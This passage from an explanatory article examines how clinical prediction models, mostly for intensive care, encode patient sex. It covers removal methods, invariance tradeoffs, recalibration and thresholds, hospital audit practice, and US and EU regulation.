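*Vectors Are Not Neutral* used this training on a language model that summarises hospital notes, with the classifier attached to the internal state at the last word. The summaries stayed about as good, but a probe's accuracy for gender at that state fell only from 0.769 to 0.700 (guessing gives 0.5), and gender was still almost perfectly predictable from the average of the states over all the words.

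An LSTM could have the same problem. If developers attach the classifier only to the hidden state at hour 48, sex may still be easy to predict from the hidden state at hour 20 or from the average over the stay. They need to attach the classifier to whichever states the hospital stores or shares.

More pressure doesn't reliably help. The same researchers did most of their tests on race, with five equally common groups, so guessing gives 0.20.

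- After 1,200 training steps, a multilayer probe on the last-word state scored 0.206. After 2,000 steps it was back up to 0.228.
- With the highest $\lambda$, the quality score for the summaries fell by half, from 14.9 to 7.2. A linear probe scored 0.228, almost the same as the 0.230 without adversarial pressure.
- When the researchers targeted the average state directly, the lowest score they could reach was 0.308.

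Results on medical images look better, but they may overstate how much information about sex was removed. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) applied adversarial training to numerical summaries of chest CT scans, which another model uses to predict lung cancer. Linear models' AUROC for predicting sex from the summaries fell from 0.999 to 0.669. A multilayer probe might recover much more, as one did from the X-ray model RAD-DINO.

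In *Debias-CLR*, Agarwal and Banerjee (2024) used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to compress patients' vital signs into representations. They then reduced the gender information in these representations with contrastive learning, which pulls some patients' representations together and pushes others apart.

#### Does hiding sex narrow the gap?

The most informative experiment on this question is on skin lesions. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise malignant lesions, using training sets with different shares of women and men. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarial one and with one rewarded for predicting sex correctly.

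Both special training methods narrowed or closed the accuracy gap when women made up at least half of the training patients. When men were the majority, neither helped much, and the networks remained more accurate for men.

Hiding sex and encouraging the network to encode it therefore had similar effects on the gap, so the improvement probably did not come from removing information about sex. Instead, a second task of either kind may keep a network from overfitting, which would help whichever group it had fitted badly.

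### Liao and Voldman's autoencoder

Liao and Voldman tried a different approach on ICU data, which was to collect the information about sex in one place so that developers could discard it. Their model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record into a short summary and then reconstructs the record from it. The summary has two parts. The reserved part, $b$, is a single number per hour that should contain sex. The rest, $z$, should contain everything else, and only $z$ feeds the SOFA forecast. Training makes the following sum as large as possible:

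$$\frac{\beta}{T}\,\text{ELBO} \;+\; \alpha \log p(\text{sex} \mid b) \;-\; \gamma\, D(z, b) \;-\; \theta\, L_{\text{SOFA}}$$

- The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is the usual target for this type of network. It rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the summaries close to a standard bell curve. Liao and Voldman divided it by the length of the record, $T$, which improved the results.
- The $\alpha$ term rewards $b$ for predicting sex.
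- $D(z,b)$ measures how far $z$ and $b$ are from being statistically independent, so the $\gamma$ term discourages $z$ from repeating what $b$ contains. A second small network estimates this quantity during training.
- $L_{\text{SOFA}}$ is the squared error of the SOFA forecast, and $\theta$ sets how much it counts. (This $\theta$ is a single setting, unlike the network weights above.)

They trained the model on patients with sepsis and varied $\theta$:

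| Setting | SOFA error, points | AUROC for sex from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1$ | 1.91 | 0.828 |
| $\theta = 5$ | 1.78 | 0.808 |
| $\theta = 10$ | 1.73 | 0.806 |
| $\theta = 5$, ELBO divided by length | 1.75 | 0.817 |
| Separate ordinary models | 1.69 | 0.857 |

They preferred the setting in the fourth row, where the SOFA error was 3.6% higher than the ordinary model's. The increase was 2.4% when they reserved $b$ for age instead of sex, and 4.1% when they reserved it for race. An increase of 0.06 points on a 24-point scale would rarely matter to a patient. Reserving space for all three attributes at once raised the error more, to between 1.90 and 2.91 points.

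The increase may not come from losing information about sex. Adding sex and other fixed facts to the ordinary model hadn't reduced its error, so there was little to lose. An autoencoder also has to reconstruct the whole record, which competes with the forecast, and giving the forecast more weight reduced the error from 1.91 to 1.73. Training the same autoencoder without the two terms that involve $b$ would show how much of the increase comes from separating out sex.

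The AUROC of 0.817 measures how well the reserved part, $b$, captures sex. It does not directly measure how much information about sex remains in $z$, the part that makes the forecast. The $\gamma$ term discourages overlap between the two, but $z$ could still hold information that $b$ missed. Some was missed, since the raw measurements allow an AUROC of 0.857. Fitting a probe to predict sex from $z$ would test this directly.

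Liao and Voldman also didn't report SOFA errors for women and men separately. Their experiment shows that an ICU model can collect much of the information about sex in one place with a small loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that discarding that part narrows an accuracy gap between the sexes.

### When removal creates a gap

Suppose removal worked perfectly. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, a paper from September, argue that this could itself be unfair. They distinguish two goals:

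- Under marginal invariance, hidden states have the same distribution among all women as among all men. No probe of any kind could then beat chance. Most removal methods aim for this.
- Under class-conditional invariance, the distributions match among the women and men who die, and separately among those who survive. They can still differ overall if more women die than men.

With marginal invariance, a readout that uses only the hidden state must raise alarms for the same share of women and men. Take a hospital where 200 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men die, and let the alarm sound for 150 patients of each sex. Even if the model ranked patients perfectly within each sex, this would be the result:

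| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 100 |
| Alarms | 150 | 150 |
| Deaths caught | 150 (75%) | 100 (100%) |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
| Patients misclassified | 5% | 5% |

The alarm misses a quarter of the women who die and none of the men. A model that could use the difference between the sexes might flag every patient who dies.

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. If a share $p$ of each sex sets off the alarm and a share $\pi$ of that sex dies, the model must misclassify at least $|p - \pi|$ of them. Adding the two sexes together gives

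$$e_{\text{women}} + e_{\text{men}} \;\ge\; |\pi_{\text{women}} - \pi_{\text{men}}|$$

where $e$ is the share of patients misclassified. In the example, both sides equal 10%, so no model with equal alarm rates could do better.

This limit is mild for ICU deaths. In the data of Röösli and colleagues, death rates for women and men differed by 2.4 percentage points at Stanford and 0.5 in Boston, and any real mortality model misclassifies far more patients than that. The effect on calibration is more noticeable. A Stanford model with perfect marginal invariance would predict the same average risk for both sexes. If that average were correct for the hospital overall, it would be about 1.4 points too low for women and 1 point too high for men.

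Class-conditional invariance avoids the unequal sensitivity, but when death rates differ, an alarm indicates a different risk for women than for men. Suppose the model catches 75% of deaths and has a false-positive rate of 10% in each sex. In the hospital above, 65% of the alarms for women would be correct but only 45% of those for men. Class-conditional invariance can also hide real differences in illness. If the women who died were generally less ill on arrival than the men who died, the network would have to represent different degrees of illness in the same way.

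Class-conditional invariance also transfers better between hospitals. A model that has it at one hospital keeps it at another with different death rates, provided that patients of the same sex and outcome have similar measurements at both. Marginal invariance doesn't carry over in this way. A model with no trace of sex in Boston could show one at Stanford just because women die at a higher rate than men there.

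#### The experiments

Parikh and colleagues tested these arguments on five tables of data about people, covering subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and on two chest X-ray tasks. They increased the difference between groups by deleting half of one group's positive cases. In the X-ray tasks, they deleted half of the women who had the condition. The table shows four of the seven results. The probe column gives the best AUROC for predicting the group, and the last two columns give differences between groups.

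| Task | Training | Task AUROC | Probe | Error-rate gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Adult income | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
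| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On the Dutch data, trying to enforce marginal invariance removed nearly all the information about group and made the error-rate gap six times as large. This is the new bias the paper warns about. Across all seven tasks, though, the gap grew in four and shrank in three, including both medical tasks.

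Part of the reason is that removal was incomplete on the X-rays, where a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that removal was also incomplete in earlier reports of success, and that the milder reduction in encoding helped by limiting overfitting. Attempting removal also worsened the X-ray models' calibration. For fluid in the lungs, the error in average predicted risk was 10 percentage points larger for one sex than for the other, compared with 1 point before.

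They don't reject removal in every case, because marginal invariance does less harm where the groups have nearly equal rates of the outcome or where developers apply it only weakly. Death rates in ICUs are often close to equal for women and men, so their objection is weaker there. All their ordinary models encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required, and they recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that keeps the model accurate. None of their experiments used records that follow patients over time, and they created the largest differences between groups themselves.

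### Models trained with and without sex

The simplest way to measure the value of the sex field is to train a model twice, once with it and once without. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, with a transformer that uses blood tests over time to predict complications in the next two years. They trained it on data from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer.

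| Test patients | Change in AUROC without sex | Change in AUROC without age |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| MIMIC-IV | −0.014 | −0.013 |
| US myeloma registry | −0.029 | −0.024 |

Removing sex from the inputs hardly changed accuracy in Munich, but the network could still infer it from the remaining inputs. These included age, creatinine and two estimates of kidney function, which laboratories calculate from creatinine, age and sex. The American registry lacks both estimates, and removing sex reduced accuracy most there.

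These results are also hard to generalize to other patients, because sex partly indicated which cancer a patient had. Every man in the Munich data had myeloma, and most of the women had ovarian cancer. The AUROC was 0.721 among women and 0.678 among men, but 0.740 for all patients together, so some of the overall accuracy came from telling the two groups apart.

#### DiffImp

In *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, Karim, Pias and colleagues test ICU models with a method called DiffImp. It trains the same model four ways (with no demographic fields, with gender, with race, and with both) and compares the predictions. They applied it to an LSTM, a transformer and the language model BERT, each using data from the first 48 hours of a stay in MIMIC-III or eICU to predict death.

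Adding gender slightly lowered AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of deaths and survivors that a model identifies). Adding demographic fields lowered the LSTM's sensitivity (the share of deaths it identified) from 62% to 56% on MIMIC-III, while adding both gender and race raised it from 58% to 62% on eICU. None of the differences was statistically significant over three training runs.

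The changes in sensitivity partly reflect the alarm threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each version. For the LSTM on MIMIC-III, the threshold ranged from 0.17 to 0.28.

Karim and colleagues also counted the patients whose prediction switched when they added gender. For the transformer on MIMIC-III, 5.1% of women and 2.7% of men switched correctly from predicted death to predicted survival. All three models made more of these switches for women than for men, both correct and incorrect. But retraining with a new random seed also changes individual predictions, sometimes by a lot, as Dusenberry and colleagues found and Karim and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing two versions trained without gender but with different seeds would show how many switches to expect by chance.

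#### An average gain that hides losses

*When to Use Demographic Data in Healthcare Models*, by Zeleke, Berger-Wolf and Ning, compared two LSTMs that predict which patients will have to return to the ICU. The models were identical except that one received gender, ethnicity and insurance type. Adding those fields raised sensitivity by about 2% overall, and both women and men gained on average. But sensitivity fell by about 13% among women with government insurance and rose among men with the same insurance, a difference in benefit of roughly 40%.

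Some of this is probably noise, since Zeleke and colleagues warn that results fluctuate more in small groups. They also added all the fields at once, so the effect of sex alone can't be separated out, and they didn't report false alarms, which may have risen as well.

### How extra information can harm a group

Giving a model more information about people can make it less accurate for some of them. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) explains this with an invented example. A simple model can add a fixed amount of risk for being young and a fixed amount for being female, but it can't treat young women as a special case.

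| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Without age and sex, the model classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 errors. With them, it makes only 24 errors, but all of them come from classifying healthy young women as ill. Training reduces the total error, even if the remaining errors all fall on one group.

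In real data on sleep apnoea, adding sex and age group lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. These groups had only 123 and 49 people, so the increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one among the men. These error rates are from the training data, though Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the pattern also appeared in test data.

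They propose two conditions for what they call fair use of such a field. First, each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model trained without the field. Second, no group should get more accurate predictions by reporting a different group, as would happen if predictions for women improved when their records said "M". Checking both conditions requires training one extra model and making a comparison for every group, with a margin of error. If either condition fails for a group, the developers can give that group the predictions of whichever model works better for it.

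An LSTM can learn special cases that the simple model can't, but only with enough examples. Many of the small groups in the October study of MIMIC-IV had too few deaths for a model to learn a special rule or for anyone to check whether it had learned a bad one.

Developers of everyday clinical calculators seldom seem to reconsider whether to include sex. Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao (2026), in *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties*, reviewed 602 tools on the website MDCalc and found that 112 use gender or sex, either to add or subtract points or to interpret another input, such as a blood test. Fewer than half of the 112 came with a written justification, and developers had updated only five since releasing them. Interpreting a blood test by sex has a specific biological reason that others can check, whereas a fixed number of points may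 combine biology, differences in care and the habits of the hospitals where the developers collected their data.

### Correcting the output instead

Developers can also leave the network alone and adjust its risk scores. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, on recent patients:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + c\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Fitting $a$ separately for each sex would correct the creatinine example. With $c = 1$, an $a$ of 0.35 raises the women's predicted risk from 15% to 20%, and an $a$ of −0.46 lowers the men's from 15% to 10%. But the correction applies to every patient of that sex. If a woman's predicted risk of 15% came from a head injury, where sex may make no difference, it would also rise to 20%. A network that received sex as an input could learn to apply the correction only to creatinine.

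*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a model in use in a hospital system that overestimated risk for both sexes, but more for women. The calibration intercepts were −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men. If the calibration slope had been correct, these would mean that the model overstated the odds about 4.4 times for women and 2.4 times for men. Recalibration brought the intercepts to −0.11 for women and 0 for men. The Brier score, which measures overall error in the predicted risks, improved for men but not clearly for women.

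Using a separate threshold for each sex is simpler still. In the earlier example, where every woman's score was half a point too low, lowering the women's threshold by half a point raises their sensitivity from 50% to 69% and their false-positive rate from 7% to 16%, so both rates match the men's. Changing the threshold can't help if the model ranks women's risks badly, because the ranking stays the same.

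*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, a 2026 study outside intensive care, tested separate thresholds for women and men on three models that ranked risk about equally well in both. The thresholds reduced the gap in error rates by 57%, 44% and 13%, without retraining. The error rates had differed even though sex was an input to these models and the strongest predictor in one of them.

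Two heart disease calculators, the American pooled cohort equations and the British QRISK3, both use sex, yet *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction* found that they identify a much smaller share of the women who go on to develop disease than of the men. Women's risks are lower on average, so fewer women reach the treatment threshold, which is a ten-year risk of 7.5% in the United States and 10% in Britain. According to the paper, lowering the threshold to 5% for women would substantially increase the share of future patients identified among them. A woman with a 6% risk would then qualify for treatment, but a man with the same risk would not. Whether that is fairer depends on whether treating equal risks equally matters more than missing the same share of future patients in each sex.

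Adjustments can also move a gap from one measure to another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of pneumonia detection, a fairness correction reduced the difference in false-positive rates between women and men from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The difference in sensitivity grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, although its margin of error included zero.

Separate thresholds and separate recalibration require the patient's sex whenever the model runs, but sex may be missing from the record or the law may restrict its use. The hospital could instead lower the threshold for everyone. In the example with shifted scores, a single threshold low enough to catch 69% of the women who die would catch 84% of the men who die, but it would also raise the men's false-positive rate from 16% to 31%.

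## What should a hospital check before and after using such a model?

Before relying on a model, a hospital should measure, separately for its own female and male patients, how often the model misses events, raises false alarms and misstates risk. It should keep measuring once the model is in use, because patients and equipment change and because staff acting on useful alarms changes the data. Probing the model's hidden state for sex is the lowest priority, and most hospitals can skip it. US and EU law both address sex discrimination by such tools, but neither requires a probe.

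### From a gap to a number of patients

A missed alarm harms a patient if it would have led staff to act sooner. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis raises mortality. *Predicting acute clinical deterioration with interpretable machine learning* (Boulitsakis Logothetis, Green and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence linking late recognition to preventable hospital deaths.

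False alarms take staff away from other patients, and frequent ones lead them to ignore the system. Comparing alarm counts means little unless the models have the same sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 87%, the model that Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues built for emergency admissions in Salford raised 9.4 alerts a day, compared with 12.0 for the standard British warning score.

The harm from a wrong risk estimate depends on the decision it informs. If a model understates women's risk, a triage nurse may make them wait longer. If it overstates their risk, a doctor may come sooner, but the team could also become more likely to limit their treatment.

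Take an invented ICU whose alarm is meant to sound before circulatory failure:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 600 | 900 |
| Patients with a circulatory failure | 120 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 80% |
| Failures missed | 36 | 36 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms | 48 | 72 |

The alarm misses 36 failures a year in each sex, so a manager who only counted missed failures would see no difference. But its sensitivity is 10 points lower for women than for men. If the two were equal at the men's level, the alarm would miss 24 failures in women a year, 12 fewer than it does now.

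Staff would notice some of those 12 without an alarm. If they spotted 8 just as quickly, and the delay raised the risk of death for the other 4 by 10 percentage points, the gap would cause about one death every two and a half years. If the risk scores follow bell curves with equal spread, lowering the women's threshold until the alarm caught 80% of their failures would add about 32 false alarms a year. The staff who answer the alarms should help decide whether that is worthwhile.

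### Start with the decision

A hospital should define exactly what its audit will test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, recommend specifying the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates. Before seeing any results, the hospital should also write down the alarm threshold, who responds to an alarm, and the largest accuracy gap between women and men it will accept. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds.

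A hospital should test the model in the way staff will use it. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy* reports that one sepsis model, applied to ICU patients in Berlin, had an AUROC of 0.67 with hourly predictions but 0.61 with one prediction per patient at a fixed time before onset. Another common method takes the highest score from each patient's stay. Longer stays tend to have higher maximums by chance alone, so if men stayed longer than women, this method could show a gap unrelated to the hourly alarms.

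It also matters whether staff learn anything new from an alarm. Yang and colleagues describe an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool built into hospital record software. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning. An updated version's AUROC fell by only about 0.02 in a similar test, so the problem isn't universal.

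This could make the timing of alarms differ between women and men. If doctors suspect sepsis later in women, a model that relies on doctors' orders will also raise the alarm later for them. The hospital can check by measuring the time from the alarm to the first order for an antibiotic, lactate test or blood culture, separately for each sex.

### Measure women and men separately

A developer's accuracy figures may not hold at other hospitals. The developer of the early Epic model reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. The Berlin model's AUROC fell from 0.84 on MIMIC-IV, the data it was developed on, to 0.67 on other data. These comparisons don't separate women from men, but a model that loses this much accuracy could easily have a different accuracy gap between them too.

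The hospital should first run the model on its own past patients, then on live data, recording the predictions without showing them to staff. The live run can reveal faults that don't show up in past records, such as blood results that reach the model hours after their recorded time.

For each sex, the audit should report sensitivity, false-positive rate and calibration at the chosen threshold. A bootstrap gives the uncertainty in the gap:

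1. Draw a random sample of patients with replacement, as large as the original group, keeping all of a patient's stays together.
2. Calculate the women's figure minus the men's.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In the invented ICU, one year of data would give a margin of about ±10 points on the sensitivity gap. The hospital would need roughly two years of records for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. If it had decided to accept a gap of up to 5 points, it could read the result like this:

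| 95% range, women minus men | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to +4 points | The gap is small enough |
| −17 to −6 points | The gap is too large |
| −14 to +4 points | There is not enough data to tell |

People often report the last result as "no significant difference", although it is compatible with the alarm missing many more women.

To check calibration, the hospital can add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of failures that occurred. Suppose the risks for the 600 women add up to 96 expected failures, but 120 women have one. If the predicted risks were right, the count would usually fall within about 18 of 96, so the model probably understates women's risk. The hospital should repeat the comparison among patients close to the threshold, because errors at high and low risks can cancel out in the total.

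Staff will also care about the share of alarms that are correct, which tends to be lower for the sex with the lower event rate. The audit tool FAMEWS, from Hoche and colleagues, can recalculate this share as if both sexes had the same event rate.

### Look for the cause, and probe only if it matters

If the gap is too large, the hospital should next find out why. For each measurement, FAMEWS compares typical values between groups, how often the measurement is missing, and how much the model relies on it. If staff measure lactate less often in women, for example, the hospital may need to change how it tests patients rather than replace the model. Chart reviews and matched comparisons can test for missed diagnoses and differences in case mix.

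The hospital can then recalibrate the risks, set separate thresholds, ask for a retrained model or decline to use the model. None of these requires a probe. If the audit finds no gap, a probe that predicts sex well is no reason to reject the model. If a new threshold would close a gap, the hospital can change the threshold whether or not the hidden state encodes sex.

A probe is worth running if the hidden states will leave the system that holds the patient records, or if the developer is willing to retrain the network or erase sex from it. In the second case, the developer should follow the probe with an erasure test. The hospital will probably need the developer's help with both tests, because a purchased model may return only a risk score.

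When a developer says a model "doesn't use sex", this usually means only that sex is not an input. The LSTM that Röösli and colleagues tested had no sex input, but its risk estimates at Stanford were still less accurate for women. To audit for such a gap, the hospital has to keep the sex field even if it never gives it to the model. It can store predictions under a patient number and join them to the sex field only for the audit.

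### Small groups and wrong entries

A hospital will want to check smaller groups, such as women admitted after an injury. FAMEWS can leave out groups with too few events, but its default minimum is one event, which is far too low for estimating sensitivity. If the alarm catches 8 of 12 failures in a group, the true sensitivity could be from about 39% to 86%.

Hospitals that use the same model can pool their results, provided they also check for differences between hospitals. A statistical model can pull each small group's estimate towards the average, which makes the figures steadier but may hide a group for which the alarm works badly. With only 12 failures, clinicians can also read the records of the four that the alarm missed. They won't get a reliable percentage, but they may find a common fault, such as a measurement that never reached the model.

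The sex field is wrong or incomplete for some patients. If 1% of the patients recorded as each sex were actually of the other sex, a true accuracy gap of 10 points would appear as 9.8, so errors this rare would barely affect the comparison between women and men. But the averages for women and men don't show how accurate the model is for transgender and intersex patients, and a hospital may have too few of these patients to measure that separately.

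A hospital can still check predictions for individual patients. If sex is an input, the software can run the model with both entries and alert the clinician when the entry determines whether the patient crosses the alarm threshold. If sex isn't an input, the hospital should look for inputs calculated from it, such as estimated kidney function or ventilator settings based on predicted weight. A sex entry that misdescribes the patient's body can make these inputs wrong too.

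### After the model goes live

A model's accuracy can change without anyone altering its weights, for example if the laboratory buys a new analyser or the ICU starts admitting more patients after heart surgery. For a model that predicts organ failure scores, a switch from SOFA to SOFA-2 would change the outcome itself.

The hospital can look for warning signs before outcomes are known by tracking the average predicted risk, the share of missing inputs and the number of alarms for each sex every month. But the invented ICU would have only about 11 alarms a month for women, and chance alone could move that number between 5 and 18. A single unusual month justifies checking the data feed but not changing the threshold. Sensitivity and calibration should be measured over longer periods, perhaps a rolling year or two. The hospital should also repeat the audit after every update from the developer.

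#### When alarms change the outcomes

Alarms that work make later audits harder to interpret. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would have a circulatory failure without early treatment, and the alarm sounds in time for 80 of each. Staff respond better to the men's alarms, so they prevent 40 of those 80 failures in men but only 20 of the 80 in women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected without early treatment | 100 | 100 |
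| Alarms before those failures | 80 | 80 |
| Failures prevented | 20 | 40 |
| Failures that still happen | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, failures with an alarm | 60 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 75% | 67% |

The model works equally well for both sexes, but the audit makes it look 8 points better for women because alarms for women led to less effective treatment. When treatment prevents a failure, the alarm also looks false in the records. If the developer retrains the network on these records, the network may learn to give similar patients lower risks, especially those who resemble the men.

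The figures from the silent run are therefore valuable, because no alarm had affected them. Once the model is live, the hospital should record each alarm, how long staff took to respond and what they did, then compare women with men. It should also track the number of failures per 100 patients of each sex, which matters more than the response to alarms. To learn whether the alarms help, it could introduce them in one unit at a time and compare those units with the ones still waiting.

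Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on hospital AI, describes a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted insurance approvals. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. An ICU is a different setting, but it would also need to keep both the model's output and the staff's decision to know how often they disagree.

### What US law requires

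Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including sex discrimination, by health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of title 45 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include ICU prediction models. It also requires hospitals to make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" sex or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

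This wording fits models that take sex as an input. A network that uses only vital signs and blood results may fall outside both duties, even if it encodes sex strongly. A lawyer could argue that height or haemoglobin "measures" sex, but the regulation doesn't settle the point. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the use of such a model. The regulation sets no maximum accuracy gap and doesn't mention hidden states, so a hospital that audits only tools with a sex input could miss models that encode sex without receiving it.

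In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would not enforce the Section 1557 provisions on gender identity that a federal court had struck down, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* (2026). The ban on sex discrimination remains, but transgender patients have less federal protection. In 2026 the department also stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, but not sex.

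#### The disappearing label

Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, validation and known limits. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of "specific demographic data" as one of these facts, so a buyer could find out whether sex was an input. The list did not require a test of the model's hidden state.

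ONC, the federal office that oversees the certification of health-record software, is ending this requirement with a new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirement applies until then. ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and ultimately removed 14, but it still dropped the label. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons included that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care and that the work of producing them discouraged investment.

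The label was more useful to the committee deciding whether to buy a tool than to clinicians, who were probably never its main readers. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and asking for them again at every update. A hospital concerned about sex differences should also ask for separate results for women and men with the number of events in each group, a list of inputs calculated from sex, and permission to run the model on local records.

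#### The FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if it meets certain conditions, including that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A recurrent network that analyses repeated measurements and raises urgent alarms would have difficulty meeting these conditions. However, Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health-record software fall outside the FDA's review.

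The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers report performance in relevant groups, including by sex, and describe how they will monitor the device after sale. These recommendations are not binding, and they don't include a probe. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, which lets a developer change the model as planned without a new application. A hospital using a model with such a plan should ask for notice of each update so that it can repeat its audit.

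### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body under the EU's device rules. Software that informs treatment in intensive care will usually need this assessment.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, including sex discrimination. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people hospitals will use the system on. Where appropriate, developers must state in the instructions how well the system performs for specific groups. Hospitals must follow those instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

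The Act sets no limit on the accuracy gap between women and men, and it does not specifically require developers to test hidden states. Developers could still use a probe to help look for bias. Under strict conditions, the Act allows them to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Sex by itself is not on the EU's list of such data, but the health records needed for an audit are.

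The original text applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Either way, they do not yet apply in December 2026. The existing device rules already require manufacturers to show that their software is safe and to monitor it after sale.

### What a published study should report

Hospitals often begin with a published study, and they can use reporting guidelines to check what it leaves out. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients, and explain any steps they took to make the model fair. A study that gives only an overall AUROC and says results were "similar" for women and men would not meet this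 standard.

DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when a small number of clinicians first use a system with real patients. Its topics include how staff use the advice and what errors occur. Yang and colleagues treat their checks on timing and clinical judgement as an addition to both guidelines, because a study can report a model's accuracy properly and still test the model when doctors already know the patient is ill.

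Neither guideline sets a standard that a model has to meet, and neither includes a probe for the patient's sex. A paper could follow TRIPOD+AI and still report that its model misses twice as many deaths in women as in men.
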